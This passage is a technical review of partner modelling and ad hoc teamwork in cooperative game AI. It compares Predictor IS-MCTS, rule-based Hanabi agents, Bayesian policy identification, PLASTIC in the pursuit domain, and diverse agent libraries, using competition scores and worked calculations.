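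If the searcher is player 1, it can see hands 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its model of player 2 needs hands 1, 3, 4 and 5. Walton-Rivers and colleagues conclude that the searcher can't supply hand 1, its own hand, without breaking the rules of Hanabi, and that these partners therefore can't be used as models.

IS-MCTS already guesses the searcher's hand for every simulation, and the partner model can use that guess instead of the real hand without breaking the game's rules. The formulas also show that the guess matters less than it seems to.

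When the searcher gives the hint, its partners leave its hand out of their sums. They use only hands that the searcher can see, so it can predict exactly how they will read the hint without needing to understand the code. If it tries a hint that stands for 7 instead of 6, the partners read 1, 5, 1 and 3 instead of 0, 4, 0 and 2. Every instruction is off by one, and the simulations show what happens when the partners follow these instructions.

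When a simulated partner gives the hint, the guess of the searcher's hand affects which hint it chooses. If player 2 gives the hint, its sum includes the number for that guessed hand. Players 3, 4 and 5 see the same guessed hand and subtract the same number, so the guess cancels out and all three get the right instruction. Only the instruction to the searcher depends on the guess.

A bad guess does cause errors when a partner gave the hint in the real game, before the search began. Say it was player 3. The value of $g$ is now fixed, and the simulated player 2 works out its instruction by subtracting the numbers of hands 1, 4 and 5. If the guess gives hand 1 the wrong number, player 2 gets the wrong instruction. With all eight numbers equally likely, this would happen in seven simulations out of eight. However, the searcher received the same hint and can decode its own number from it, so it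 can reject every guess that doesn't match. (This is a simple case of using a partner's action to improve the guess.)

So the objection doesn't justify leaving these partners out altogether, but there are better reasons to treat them as a special case. Walton-Rivers and colleagues point out in their account of the competition that the original code works only with five players and assumes that all of them use it. Search can be combined with the code, as Bouzy (2017) did in *Hanabi*, where he also extended the code to smaller teams.

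The objection would also rule out partners that the 2017 tests included. IGGI's third rule looks for the next player with a useful card, and in a two-player game that can only be the searcher. Suppose the searcher opens the game with a hint that doesn't let IGGI prove any card playable, and none of IGGI's five cards is a 1. The searcher can't see 45 of the cards, and 15 of them are 1s. The chance that its own hand contains no 1 is

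$$\binom{30}{5} \Big/ \binom{45}{5} \approx 0.12.$$

In about 88% of simulations, the searcher's hand contains a playable 1 and IGGI gives a hint about it. In the other 12%, IGGI discards. Its real move depends on the searcher's real hand, just as a hat-guessing player's hint does.

Other rules depend on the searcher's hand to different degrees. The Internal and Outer agents give hints only to the next player, so the searcher's hand affects their choice of hint only when the searcher sits next. Rules that estimate whether a card is playable use every visible card, including the searcher's, but one wrong card in the guessed hand will usually change the odds only slightly. Under the hat-guessing code, the searcher's hand affects every hint a partner gives.

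### From a million sequences to 32

A model also makes the tree much smaller. In a four-player game, a player has at most 32 moves. If the search considers every move for all four players, one round can go in up to $32^4 = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways. If each partner's model is deterministic, each of the searcher's moves leads to exactly one series of replies, so there are only 32. The same calculation for other team sizes gives:

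| Players | Most moves per turn | Sequences in one round, all moves | Sequences with deterministic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 27,000 | 30 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,048,576 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 | 102,400,000 | 40 |

These are upper limits, since hands often contain repeated colours or ranks and some moves are illegal at times. But the difference grows quickly with depth. Two rounds of a four-player game have up to about 1.1 trillion sequences without models and 1,024 with them. Ordinary IS-MCTS tries only a small fraction of these sequences, because UCB soon selects some moves more often than others, but it still has to try each of a partner's moves at least once at every node it develops. Czechowski and Oliehoek contrast their method with the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which include the other player's moves in the tree.

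The figure of 32 applies to a single guess at the hidden cards. In the example above, IGGI is deterministic, but its reply varies with the searcher's guessed hand. It might point out the 1s, name the colour of one of them or discard a card, so there are up to seven possible replies over all the deals, still well below 20.

A model that makes random choices adds more branches. If each of the three partner models can return $k$ different actions, one round has

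$$32 \times k^3$$

sequences for each deal. With two actions each, that makes 256. Three Cautious partners that have all reached their last rule, which discards one of four cards at random, make 2,048. If the models choose among all 32 moves, the number is back to about a million.

This count gives rare and common actions equal weight, so it overstates how much search a stochastic model needs. If each of the three partners takes its most likely action 90% of the time, all three do so in $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of the simulations, so most of the search still goes into one series of replies. The rarer replies appear about as often as the model predicts.

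Czechowski and Oliehoek avoid the extra branches by always using the action to which their model gives the highest probability. This can distort the averages. If one of Cautious's four cards is the team's last red 5, Cautious has a 25% chance of discarding it. Sampling from the model will produce this loss in about a quarter of the simulations, whereas always using the same choice will produce it in all of them or none.

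Drawing cards could also enlarge the tree, since a player may draw any of up to 25 different cards. Goodman reports that his program and the one by Walton-Rivers and colleagues both avoid this by having simulations with the same moves share a node, whatever cards the players drew. He calls this formally incorrect but says it takes much less computation. Czechowski and Oliehoek face a similar problem with robots whose movements sometimes fail. Their search samples at most 20 resulting states for each action and then reuses them.

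### Searching only one move ahead

A partner model can help even without a search tree. Walton-Rivers and colleagues also tested a one-step search, which uses UCB to choose among the searcher's current moves and then simulates the rest of the game with a rule-based agent. When that agent is IGGI, the search estimates the value of the red 2 hint correctly, because the simulated partner plays the card in the rollout.

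Unlike Predictor IS-MCTS, the one-step search assumes that the searcher will follow the rule list from its next turn on. That is usually better than moving at random, but the search can't discover a good second move that the rules wouldn't make. Suppose a partner needs two hints before it can prove that a card is playable. A rollout policy that gives hints at random, as Flawed does, will give the needed second hint only by luck. Predictor IS-MCTS can find that hint by searching, if its tree reaches that far.

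In these tests, the one-step search used the same rule list to model every partner, while Predictor IS-MCTS had a copy of each partner's policy. The one-step search generally scored about the same as its rule list alone.

Bouzy's one-step search gained more. It sampled 1,000 deals for each decision, and its best rollout policy assumed that a card was playable if the previous player had given a hint about it. According to Goodman's figures, searching raised this policy's average score from 15.9 to 19.0 with two players and from 19.7 to 21.1 with four. Bouzy's games allowed hints that match no cards, which the published rules forbid. The search took the equivalent of about ten seconds per move, compared with one second in the tests by Walton-Rivers and colleagues. This extra time may explain part of the difference.

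Czechowski and Oliehoek's simulated cleaning robots combined tree search with learned models that predicted their teammates' moves. In rollouts, each robot chose its own moves using a learned model of how it had played before, rather than at random.

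## How much better does a searcher play when it knows its partners' strategies?

In 2017, Walton-Rivers and colleagues compared Predictor IS-MCTS with ten other Hanabi agents, all playing with the same partners. Most of these agents were simple, and by 2019 the strongest programs averaged well over 20 points in teams of identical players, so the differences between the agents' scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

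### Eleven agents and seven kinds of partner

In each game, one agent under test joined a team whose other members were all copies of the same partner, such as four IGGIs. There were seven kinds of partner. One picked legal moves at random and the other six followed rule lists:

- **IGGI**, with the five rules described earlier.
- **Piers**, a version of IGGI that takes some risks. While the team has more than one life, it plays a card that is at least 60% likely to be playable. Once the deck is empty, it plays its most promising card whatever the odds.
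- **The van den Bergh rules**, which Goodman later used for rollouts.
- **Internal and Outer**, two simpler agents. Only Outer remembers which hints other players have received.
- **Flawed**, which gambles on cards that probably aren't playable.

The tested agents included all of these except Internal. The other five tested agents used search: ordinary IS-MCTS, Predictor IS-MCTS, and three one-step searches whose rollouts used IGGI, Flawed or random play.

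Each agent played 200 random seeds twice with every kind of partner and every team size from two to five, which makes

$$200 \times 2 \times 7 \times 4 = 11{,}200$$

games. The seed also fixed the agent's seat, so all the agents faced the same conditions. IS-MCTS had one second per move, in which it ran between 30,000 and 60,000 simulations, according to Williams. A team that lost its last life kept the points it had already scored.

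### What the searcher knew

Predictor IS-MCTS had a copy of every partner's program and lacked only the random seeds, which determine the programs' random choices. It could therefore run each partner's whole decision procedure as often as time allowed. Walton-Rivers and colleagues understate this when they describe it as knowing each partner's overall strategy but having "no knowledge of its internal workings".

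The missing seed mattered more with some partners than with others. IGGI's rules are almost entirely deterministic. Flawed chooses its hints at random, but its rules determine when it will gamble on a card. With the random partner, the searcher could learn from the copy only that every legal move was equally likely.

The designers gave the searcher models of its partners, so it never had to learn how they played or work out who they were. The designers acknowledge that needing to have an accurate model beforehand is a limitation of the method.

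### The scores

The table shows each agent's average score over all seven kinds of partner:

| Agent under test | All games | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piers | 11.18 | 11.91 | 11.67 | 10.89 | 10.26 |
| One-step search, IGGI rollouts | 10.97 | 11.79 | 11.34 | 10.68 | 10.09 |
| IGGI | 10.96 | 11.76 | 11.29 | 10.71 | 10.09 |
| Van den Bergh rules | 10.88 | 10.55 | 11.76 | 10.91 | 10.29 |
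| Predictor IS-MCTS | 10.74 | 8.36 | 12.14 | 11.43 | 11.02 |
| Outer | 10.20 | 10.55 | 10.64 | 9.99 | 9.62 |
| IS-MCTS | 5.90 | 4.80 | 5.44 | 6.24 | 7.14 |
| One-step search, random rollouts | 5.45 | 3.84 | 5.14 | 5.87 | 6.95 |
| One-step search, Flawed rollouts | 5.06 | 3.61 | 4.72 | 5.43 | 6.48 |
| Flawed | 5.02 | 3.52 | 4.69 | 5.43 | 6.45 |
| Random legal moves | 4.59 | 1.68 | 4.30 | 5.83 | 6.53 |

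Tree search scored 4.84 points more with the partner models than without them. This version, Predictor IS-MCTS, still finished behind Piers, a list of nine rules that does no searching, because it scored lower than Piers in two-player games. In larger teams, it had the highest score of all the agents, and its lead over the runner-up grew from 0.38 points with three players to 0.73 with five. The standard errors of these scores are about 0.11.

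Scores from different team sizes are hard to compare because a bigger team's score depends less on the agent being tested. The random agent scored 1.68 points with one partner and 6.53 with four, although it played no better. Strong agents score lower in bigger teams because each extra partner is, on average, a worse player than they are.

The gain of 4.84 points is also an overestimate of the value of knowing the partners. IS-MCTS used random moves for every player in its rollouts, while the predictor's rollouts had partners follow sensible rules, at least when the real partners were sensible players. Better rollouts alone can improve play greatly, as they did for ordinary IS-MCTS in Goodman's tests, so a searcher that assumed the wrong rule list for its partners might have made part of the same gain. Walton-Rivers later compared the predictor with a search that assumed one fixed strategy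 for its partners, and the predictor did better in Hanabi. This is better evidence that an accurate model is worth more than a plausible one.

### The trouble with two players

The predictor scored 3.78 points lower with two players than with three, while Piers scored slightly higher. Walton-Rivers and colleagues attribute the predictor's drop to its own random moves, which make up a larger share of each rollout when it has only one partner.

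A rough calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a random move loses a life one time in four. (When the hint tokens have run out, half of a player's legal moves are plays, and a blind play usually fails.) The team's three lives then last 12 of the searcher's turns on average, even if its partners never make a mistake. That is 24 moves in a two-player game, well short of a full game, but 60 in a five-player game, about as long as many games last.

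Rollouts that end early lower the averages of some moves more than others. If the searcher discards a 4 that the team will need later, most of the simulated games end before the loss shows up. A hint that would help with a later card is likewise undervalued. The search would therefore favour moves that score points soon.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A direct test would be to have the searcher follow a rule list in its own rollouts and check whether the two-player score recovered. Goodman's results suggest that random rollouts don't always lead to poor two-player scores. Re-determinizing IS-MCTS averaged 17.7 points with two players and 18.6 with three at one second per move, even though every player in its rollouts moved at random. But its tree contained only moves from nine sensible rules, so it could look further ahead before the random moves began.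 The 2017 predictor considered every legal move on its own turns, which left more of each simulated game to the rollout.

### A partner that needs watching

Flawed goes through these rules in order:

1. Play a card that is guaranteed to be playable.
2. Play the card most likely to be playable, if the chance is at least 25%.
3. Give the next player a random hint.
4. Discard a card that can no longer be played.
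5. Discard the oldest card.
6. Discard a random card.

The second rule causes most of the trouble. Suppose Flawed is about to make its first move in a two-player game, has received no hints, and can see two 1s in its partner's hand. Of the 45 cards it can't see, 13 are 1s, so each card in its hand has a 29% chance of being playable. That is high enough for Flawed to play one, and it loses a life 71% of the time. Piers and the van den Bergh rules stop taking such risks when the team has one life left, but Flawed doesn't.

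A hint can prevent this. If Flawed holds a 1 and its partner points it out before any stack has begun, the first rule applies and Flawed plays that card safely. A searcher with a copy of Flawed can predict the gamble in its simulations. It can also see Flawed's cards, so if the card Flawed is about to play is playable, the searcher can save the hint token.

With Flawed as the partner, Predictor IS-MCTS averaged 4.82 points over all team sizes. IGGI came next with 3.26, followed by Piers (3.24), the van den Bergh rules (3.23) and the one-step search with IGGI rollouts (3.21). The predictor's lead over IGGI is nearly 13 times the standard error of the difference, calculated from the standard errors Williams gives.

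This is the experiment's clearest evidence for the model itself, because general skill at Hanabi can't explain the lead. The three best rule lists scored almost the same, and none of them has a rule about partners who gamble. Comparing the searchers also helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the tree:

| Agent playing with Flawed | Has a model of Flawed | Searches beyond its next move | Average score |
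|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor IS-MCTS | Yes | Yes | 4.82 |
| IS-MCTS | No | Yes | 1.80 |
| One-step search, Flawed rollouts | Yes | No | 1.67 |
| Random legal moves | No | No | 1.65 |

Neither tree search nor the partner model helped much alone. The one-step search with Flawed rollouts modeled its partners correctly, but it also used Flawed's rules for its own later moves, so it could not plan a series of useful hints.

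Williams reports that the predictor averages 4.7 points with Flawed in games of three to five players. Given the overall average of 4.82, this implies about 5.2 points in two-player games, so the predictor's usual weakness with a single partner doesn't appear here. One likely reason is that Flawed gambles, and the searcher can give a hint before each turn of a single partner while the tokens last, but not before every turn of four. Rollouts that end early may also do less harm with Flawed, since it does tend to end games early.

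Still, 4.82 out of 25 is a poor score. The searcher can't control a reckless partner, even when it knows the partner is reckless. Under the published rules, any of these games in which the team lost its last life would have scored zero.

The 2018 competition, which Walton-Rivers and colleagues also describe, included Flawed among its partners but didn't tell entrants which partner they had. Goodman's entry averaged 3.48 points with Flawed and an evolved rule list averaged 3.31, both much closer to IGGI's score from 2017 than to the predictor's. But the competition allowed only 40 milliseconds per move, so not knowing the partner is only one possible reason these entries scored below the predictor.

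### Replacing one member of a matched team

Some partners leave little room for improvement. Williams took teams made up entirely of one agent and looked at what happened when Predictor IS-MCTS replaced one of the copies:

| Rest of the team | Score with another copy | Score with the predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 1.65 | 4.70 | 3.05 |
| Outer | 12.18 | 13.89 | 1.71 |
| Random legal moves | 1.25 | 1.90 | 0.65 |
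| IGGI | 15.10 | 15.70 | 0.60 |
| Van den Bergh rules | 16.26 | 16.51 | 0.25 |
| Piers | 16.17 | 16.39 | 0.22 |

The predictor improved every team, but the gains with the two strongest partners were small. A copy of Piers already gives hints that other copies can use. There is also little room to improve with a random partner, because no hint can change what it does. A model helps most with Flawed, which plays badly but responds to hints.

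These gains don't come entirely from the model. Replacing an Outer with any stronger player would probably help the team, even one that couldn't predict the others. Williams also left out two-player games because the predictor did badly in them, which makes the comparison more favourable to the predictor.

### A partner that follows directions

The same method had already helped in Tiny Co-op, the grid world with buttons and doors. Every agent there has to visit every goal, and all of them share the points. On a map called Airlock, the first agent can reach the goal only if the second agent opens two doors for it. The first agent then reaches a button that lets the second one through.

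In *Monte Carlo Tree Search applied to co-operative problems*, Williams, Walton-Rivers and colleagues (2015) found that two ordinary MCTS agents performed well on cooperative puzzles without communicating if they had enough computing time. MCTS even did well with a partner that moved at random.

The follower was the exception, because without a model of it, an instruction had no more effect in the search tree than a hint about the red 2 has in ordinary IS-MCTS. Walton-Rivers and colleagues report that prediction worked best with a deterministic, obedient partner like this one. They give no scores, so we can't compare the size of the gain with the one in Hanabi. They also cite an experiment by Barrett, Stone and Kraus in the pursuit domain, a test problem for teams of agents. The searcher there also had perfect knowledge of its teammates' strategy, and it did poorly when its model didn't match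 how they behaved.

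## How can a searcher tell which known strategy a partner is using?

In the 2017 tests, Predictor IS-MCTS had a copy of each partner's program. A searcher paired with an unfamiliar partner has no such copy, but it may have a library of policies that partners often follow. It can start with a guess about which policy the partner is using and revise that guess after each of the partner's moves.

### Weighing a library of policies

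In a two-player game, a searcher's library might contain only IGGI and Cautious. These policies differ only in their last rule, where IGGI discards its oldest card and Cautious discards one of its five cards at random. If the partner plays a card it can prove playable, the searcher learns nothing about which policy it is using, because both would do that. If the two policies seemed equally likely before, and the partner reaches its last rule and discards its oldest card, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of IGGI, because Cautious discards that card only one time in five. A second such discard makes the odds 25 to 1. If the last rule leads the partner to discard any other card, it can't be IGGI.

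Bayes' rule extends this to a library of any size. Write $P(m)$ for the prior, which is the probability the searcher gives to policy $m$ before the game. The partner then makes the moves $b_1, \dots, b_t$, having seen the history $\tau_k$ before move $b_k$. The posterior, meaning the searcher's revised probability for each policy, is

$$P(m \mid b_1,\dots,b_t) \propto P(m)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi_m(b_k \mid \tau_k).$$

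Each factor in the product is the likelihood of one move, meaning how often policy $m$ would make it in that situation. The searcher then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

At the start of each simulation in the search, the program draws one policy for each partner from the posterior and keeps it until the simulation ends. With odds of 5 to 1 in its favor, IGGI supplies the partner's moves in about five simulations out of six. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues point out in *Making Friends on the Fly* that drawing a new policy at every move can lead to situations that no policy in the library predicts.

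Keeping the same partner policy throughout each simulation also lets the search account for what the partner's future moves will reveal about its policy. Suppose the partner knows nothing about its hand and has no hint to give. Only Cautious would then discard its second-oldest card, so every simulation that reaches the node after that discard has Cautious as the partner, and the averages below that node are for playing with Cautious.

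A partner's move in Hanabi can depend on the searcher's own hand, so the searcher has to average over the hands it might hold to calculate a move's likelihood exactly. In the earlier example where IGGI would either hint about a 1 or discard, a discard has a likelihood of 0.12, even though IGGI is deterministic. Repeating this calculation for every policy after every move takes time.

### Goodman's partner model

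Goodman's entry for the Mixed track of the 2018 Hanabi competition drew its partner models from a library of ten policies. Eight came from the 2017 work: random play, Cautious, IGGI, Flawed, Piers, Outer, the van den Bergh rules, and Risky, which plays a card that is only 60% likely to be playable. The other two chose among the moves suggested by nine rules, picking the one with the highest expected score as estimated by the small network that the program used in place of rollouts. One of these two, called the "convention policy" here, also followed the convention that a hint picking out a single card means "play it".

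Goodman trained a second network to recognise the policies instead of calculating likelihoods exactly. He trained it on 1,000 games in which every player followed a randomly chosen policy from the library. For each move, the network received a summary of the position and the move, and predicted which policy had chosen the move. The summary included the score, the number of lives left and, for a played card, the probability that it was playable. The network had one hidden layer of 30 units and ten outputs, one probability for each policy. In the competition, the program treated these outputs as likelihoods and updated its posterior for each partner separately.

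The outputs are not quite the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs. A network trained this way estimates the probability of a policy given the position and the move. Since all ten policies were about equally common in training, its outputs are roughly proportional to

$$P(\text{position} \mid m) \times P(\text{move} \mid \text{position}, m).$$

The update should use only the second factor. The first is also evidence about the partner, but it changes little from one turn to the next, so the program counts much of it again after every move. For example, teams with Flawed often get down to their last life. Once a team has one life left, this can push the network's estimate towards Flawed after every later move, even an ordinary one.

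Goodman initially gave almost all the probability to one of the ten policies, the convention policy. The other nine each had a prior log-probability of −40, which is a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ if the logarithms are natural. Goodman calls this choice "rather arbitrary", but found that it gave better results than a uniform prior, even when the partners were a uniform mix of policies.

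The network could also make mistakes, so Goodman capped each update at $\log(10^6)$, or about 13.8, to stop a single bad estimate from ruling out a policy too quickly. One move can then change the odds between two policies by a factor of at most a million. Since $40/13.8 \approx 2.9$, at least three moves are needed to overturn the prior:

| Moves with the strongest possible evidence | Remaining gap in log-probability | Odds between the convention policy and the partner's true policy |
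|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 for the convention policy |
| 1 | 26.2 | $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ to 1 for the convention policy |
| 2 | 12.4 | 235,000 to 1 for the convention policy |
| 3 | −1.4 | 4 to 1 for the true policy |

Three moves is the minimum, and most moves provide much weaker evidence because several policies would have made them. If each move were ten times as likely under the true policy as under the convention policy, the program would need 18 moves, but each partner makes only 12 in a five-player game of 60 moves. The program might therefore have planned whole games as if its partners followed the convention policy.

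That may have done little harm. Competent partners respond to many hints in similar ways, so a good policy can predict them fairly well even if it isn't the one they are using. Relying on such a policy may also be safer than trusting the network after one or two moves. But a good score for this entry isn't necessarily evidence that it had identified its partners.

### The Mixed track

Each entry in the Mixed track played 7,000 games: 250 deals with every team size from two to five and with each of seven kinds of partner. As in the 2017 tests, the other players on the team all followed the same policy. Walton-Rivers and colleagues, who ran the competition, didn't reveal the partners beforehand and restarted every agent before each game, so an agent couldn't carry over what it had learned. (Because the partners on a team were identical, pooling their moves would have given Goodman's program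 up to four times as much evidence. Its designer expected mixed teams.)

*Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2018) describes the runner-up, a fixed list of rules with no partner model. A genetic algorithm repeatedly reordered the rules and kept the orders that scored well with the seven kinds of partner from the 2017 tests. It ran for 500 generations, each with 200 candidate lists, and each list played 560 games. The final list worked reasonably well with all seven partners, and the agent followed it regardless of which partner it had.

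The search agent averaged 13.24 points, the rule list 12.85 and an agent that moved at random 5.12. The scores of the top two with each partner were as follows:

| Partner | In the search agent's library | In the rule list's training | Search with partner model | Fixed rule list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piers | Yes | Yes | 18.09 | 17.57 | +0.52 |
| Van den Bergh rules | Yes | Yes | 17.54 | 17.10 | +0.44 |
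| Flawed | Yes | Yes | 3.48 | 3.31 | +0.17 |
| IGGI | Yes | Yes | 17.15 | 17.20 | −0.05 |
| Internal | No | Yes | 13.10 | 13.72 | −0.62 |
| Evolved | No | No | 18.71 | 18.06 | +0.65 |
| Handcrafted | No | No | 4.61 | 3.01 | +1.60 |

The last two partners were new to the entrants. Evolved, another product of a genetic algorithm, played useful cards, discarded useless ones and gave hints about useful ones. Handcrafted scored very badly even with copies of itself, because its only rule for playing cards was meant for the finesse, a human convention that gets a teammate to play a card without a direct hint about it.

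The search agent's lead averages 0.27 points with the four partners in its library and 0.54 with the other three, the opposite of what we would expect if the lead came from identifying partners. Handcrafted alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total lead. The model may still have helped with unfamiliar partners, because the posterior could have settled on a library policy that resembled them. Evolved, for instance, was much like several of the rule lists in the library. But these results give no sign that the agent won the track by recognising known partners.

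Walton-Rivers and colleagues also doubt that the modelling improved performance, and suggest that the choice of partners or the modelling technique may be the reason. Nobody entered the same search agent without its partner model, so it isn't possible to tell from the scores whether the modelling helped. The search entry and the rule list differed in much more than modelling. In the Mirror track, the search entry scored 20.57 points and the rule list scored 17.52.

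There is also a limit to what identification could have gained. Knowing the partner's policy is useful only if it changes the searcher's move. Write $V_m(a)$ for the value of move $a$ when the partner follows policy $m$. Identifying the partner before choosing a move is then worth

$$\sum_m P(m)\max_a V_m(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_m P(m)\,V_m(a).$$

Suppose a hint that points out one red card is worth 1 point with a partner that follows the "play it" convention and nothing with IGGI, while another move is worth 0.4 with either. If both partners are equally likely, the hint is the better choice, with an average of 0.5. A searcher that knew which partner it had would give the hint to the first and make the other move with IGGI, for an average of 0.7, so identifying the partner is worth 0.2 points. Identifying the partner would be worth nothing if both responded to the hint in the same way. Piers,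 IGGI and the van den Bergh rules benefit from much the same help from a teammate. Even the 2017 searcher, which had exact copies of them, improved their teams by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

For 2019, the organisers raised the time limit to one second per move and added a learning track. In this track, an agent keeps its memory between games, and each partner has a label such as "A" or "D" that always refers to the same policy, so the agent can collect evidence about a partner over many games instead of a dozen moves.

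### Four predators and a prey

Identification has worked better in the pursuit domain, where four predators on a grid try to surround a prey that moves at random. The grid wraps around at the edges, so there are no walls and the predators must block the prey on all four sides. They can see the whole grid but can't communicate. Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*, replaced one predator with a searcher and measured how many steps the team took to catch the prey.

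There are four kinds of hand-written teammate. Greedy predators head for the nearest free cell next to the prey. Teammate-aware predators leave the nearest cells to teammates who are farther away, and assume their teammates will do the same. The other two kinds choose partly at random. One of these, Probabilistic Destinations, gradually tightens a circle around the prey.

Planning with the wrong model could be worse than not planning at all. On a 5×5 grid with Teammate-aware teammates, tree search took 5.92 steps with the right model and 9.97 when it assumed they were Greedy. An agent that copied its teammates' behavior without planning took 7.41. A wrong model did little harm with the two random kinds of teammate, probably because their possible actions overlap and a plan for an unpredictable teammate has to allow for unexpected actions.

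In the next tests, the searcher had all four models but didn't know which was right. It used Bayes' rule and drew models for its simulations according to the posterior. Later, it met teams that students had written for a class, which none of its four models described. (If a teammate made a move that every model ruled out, the searcher kept its previous probabilities.)

| Teammates | Grid | Steps when copying the teammates | Steps when searching with the four-model library |
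|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Destinations (in the library) | 20×20 | 173.46 | 27.83 |
| Student teams (outside the library) | 20×20 | 37.83 | 26.47 |
| Student teams (outside the library) | 5×5 | 10.40 | 10.26 |

With Probabilistic Destinations, a searcher that knew the right model from the start took 26.14 steps, so having to identify it added fewer than two steps. More surprisingly, a searcher whose models were all wrong did much better with the student teams on the larger grid than the students' own fourth predator did. On the small grid, the same library of models brought almost no benefit.

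Barrett and colleagues then let the searcher learn a fifth model during the chase. This cut the time on the small grid from 10.26 steps to 7.98, although the model had only about 27 observed moves to learn from by the end of an average episode. At that point the searcher gave the model 67% of the weight, but the model was right only 26% of the time. Barrett and colleagues suggest it helped by making the searcher consider moves the other models ruled out, so the searcher got stuck in collisions less often.

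### Models learned from past teammates

*Making Friends on the Fly* turned this into a general method called PLASTIC. The version that uses tree search works like this:

1. Before the game, the program watches each past team for 50,000 steps and trains a decision tree to predict its members' moves from the positions around them and their last two actions.
2. When it joins a new team, it gives all these models equal weight.
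3. After each step, it reduces the weight of models that predicted the teammates' moves badly.
4. It plans with MCTS, drawing a model for each simulation according to the weights.

The third step doesn't use Bayes' rule, because one move to which a model gives zero probability would eliminate that model for good, however accurate it had been before. If a model $m$ gave probability $P(a \mid m)$ to the observed action, the program multiplies its weight by

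$$1 - \eta\,\bigl(1 - P(a \mid m)\bigr), \qquad \eta \le 0.5.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, the model's weight halves if it assigned the action probability 0 and stays the same if it assigned the action probability 1.

Suppose one model gives 90% to each of nine observed moves and 0% to a tenth, while another gives 20% to all ten. Bayes' rule eliminates the first model. The gentler rule leaves it with a weight of $0.95^9 \times 0.5 \approx 0.32$, compared with $0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$ for the second, still ahead by about 52 to 1. However, the gentler rule learns more slowly. After the nine good predictions, it would have put the first model ahead by only 62 to 1, compared with more than 750,000 to 1 under Bayes' rule. Barrett and colleagues say that informal tests supported their choice. Goodman's cap serves the same purpose but lets one move change the odds by a factor of a million instead of two.

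Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with 29 student teams on the 20×20 grid, this time counting captures in 500 steps. With only the four hand-written models, the searcher's teams averaged 13.36 captures, compared with 9.97 when it copied its teammates. The searcher did best with the teammates' actual program. It did slightly worse with a learned model of the right team, worse again when it had to find that model among all 29, and worse still when it had only the models of the other 28 teams, though it still did better than copying. It also did better than copying when its teammates came from a different year's class, so the result doesn't depend on all the teams coming from one group of students.

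How well the searcher could predict its teammates beforehand helps to explain this. On a measure where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means treating all moves as equally likely, the full learned library scored 0.301 for these 29 teams. Leaving out the model of the current team lowered the score only to 0.280, so the other students' teams must have behaved in similar ways. The hand-written library scored just 0.098 but still increased captures by a third.

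Wrong predictions are probably harder to recover from in Hanabi than in the pursuit domain, where everyone sees the whole board and a searcher that wrongly predicts a teammate's step can often correct its course on the next one. In Hanabi, a partner who misreads a hint can lose the team a life. Barrett and colleagues also assume that past and present teammates have something in common, though they didn't choose the teams to ensure this. The weights are guaranteed to settle on the true model only if the library contains it.

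When teams are mixed, storing models of individual teammates takes fewer models than storing one for each possible team. With four types of predator, three teammates can form 64 combinations, but the searcher needs only four models. Mirsky and colleagues recommend this approach for teams whose composition the agent hasn't seen before. For simulated robot soccer, where accurate planning was too difficult, Barrett and colleagues instead learned a complete policy for playing with each past team and used the policy for the team that best matched the current players.

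*RecBayes* (2025) reviews several extensions of PLASTIC to games where the agent can't see everything. BOPA handles teammates whose actions are hidden. PO-GPL is for games where the agent sees its teammates' actions but only part of the state, as in Hanabi.

### Libraries built for variety

All these results depend on which policies are in the library. If they are too similar, one fixed strategy will suit them all and there is no reason to tell them apart. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi*, therefore generated a library with variety as an explicit goal. They measured two things about each rule-based agent:

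- **Communicativeness** is how often the agent gives a hint when it has a token available.
- **Risk aversion** is how likely a card was to be playable, from the agent's point of view, averaged over the cards it played.

Dividing each measure into 20 intervals gives 400 combinations, or niches. An algorithm called MAP-Elites produced a million agents and kept the best one it found in each niche. The best of these agents scored 20.51 in two-player games with a copy of itself. When it could give a hint, it did so about 80% of the time, and it played cards that were on average a little under 50% likely to be playable. But the average over all 400 niches was only 6.69, which means much of the variety was among agents that played badly.

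In a follow-up, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, used the library to adapt to partners during play. They first had to replace risk aversion, because a partner's estimate of whether a card is playable depends on the searcher's hand, which the searcher can't see. The new measure is information per play. For each card that the partner plays, the searcher counts whether the partner knew its colour and its rank, averages the counts and divides by two. A partner that has played four cards, knowing both facts about two of them, one fact about the third and nothing about the fourth, scores

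$$\frac{2+2+1+0}{4 \times 2} = 0.625.$$

Everyone at the table can calculate this, since hints are public.

Their agent had a specialized strategy for every partner in the library and a general one for the library as a whole. During a game, it estimated the partner's niche from the two measures and played the matching specialized strategy. When the estimate was right, this could work better than the general strategy, even with partners from outside the library. In practice, the agent couldn't estimate the niche accurately, which Canaan and colleagues attribute to interference between the agent's own behavior and its partner's.

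The measure reflects the situations the partner has been in as well as its policy. If the searcher always gives two hints about a playable card, its partner will usually know both colour and rank by the time it plays, and will score close to 1. If the searcher gives fewer hints, the same partner might gamble and score 0.5.

Bayes' rule has an advantage here because each likelihood depends on the situation in which the partner moved. It compares what each policy would have done with the hints the partner had, so a partner doesn't look cautious just because the searcher gave it many hints. But the program needs policies it can query, not just two numbers describing each one. The version published later as *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad Hoc Partners in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) has a "Bayesian Meta-Agent" that maintains a belief distribution over its partner's possible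 policies.

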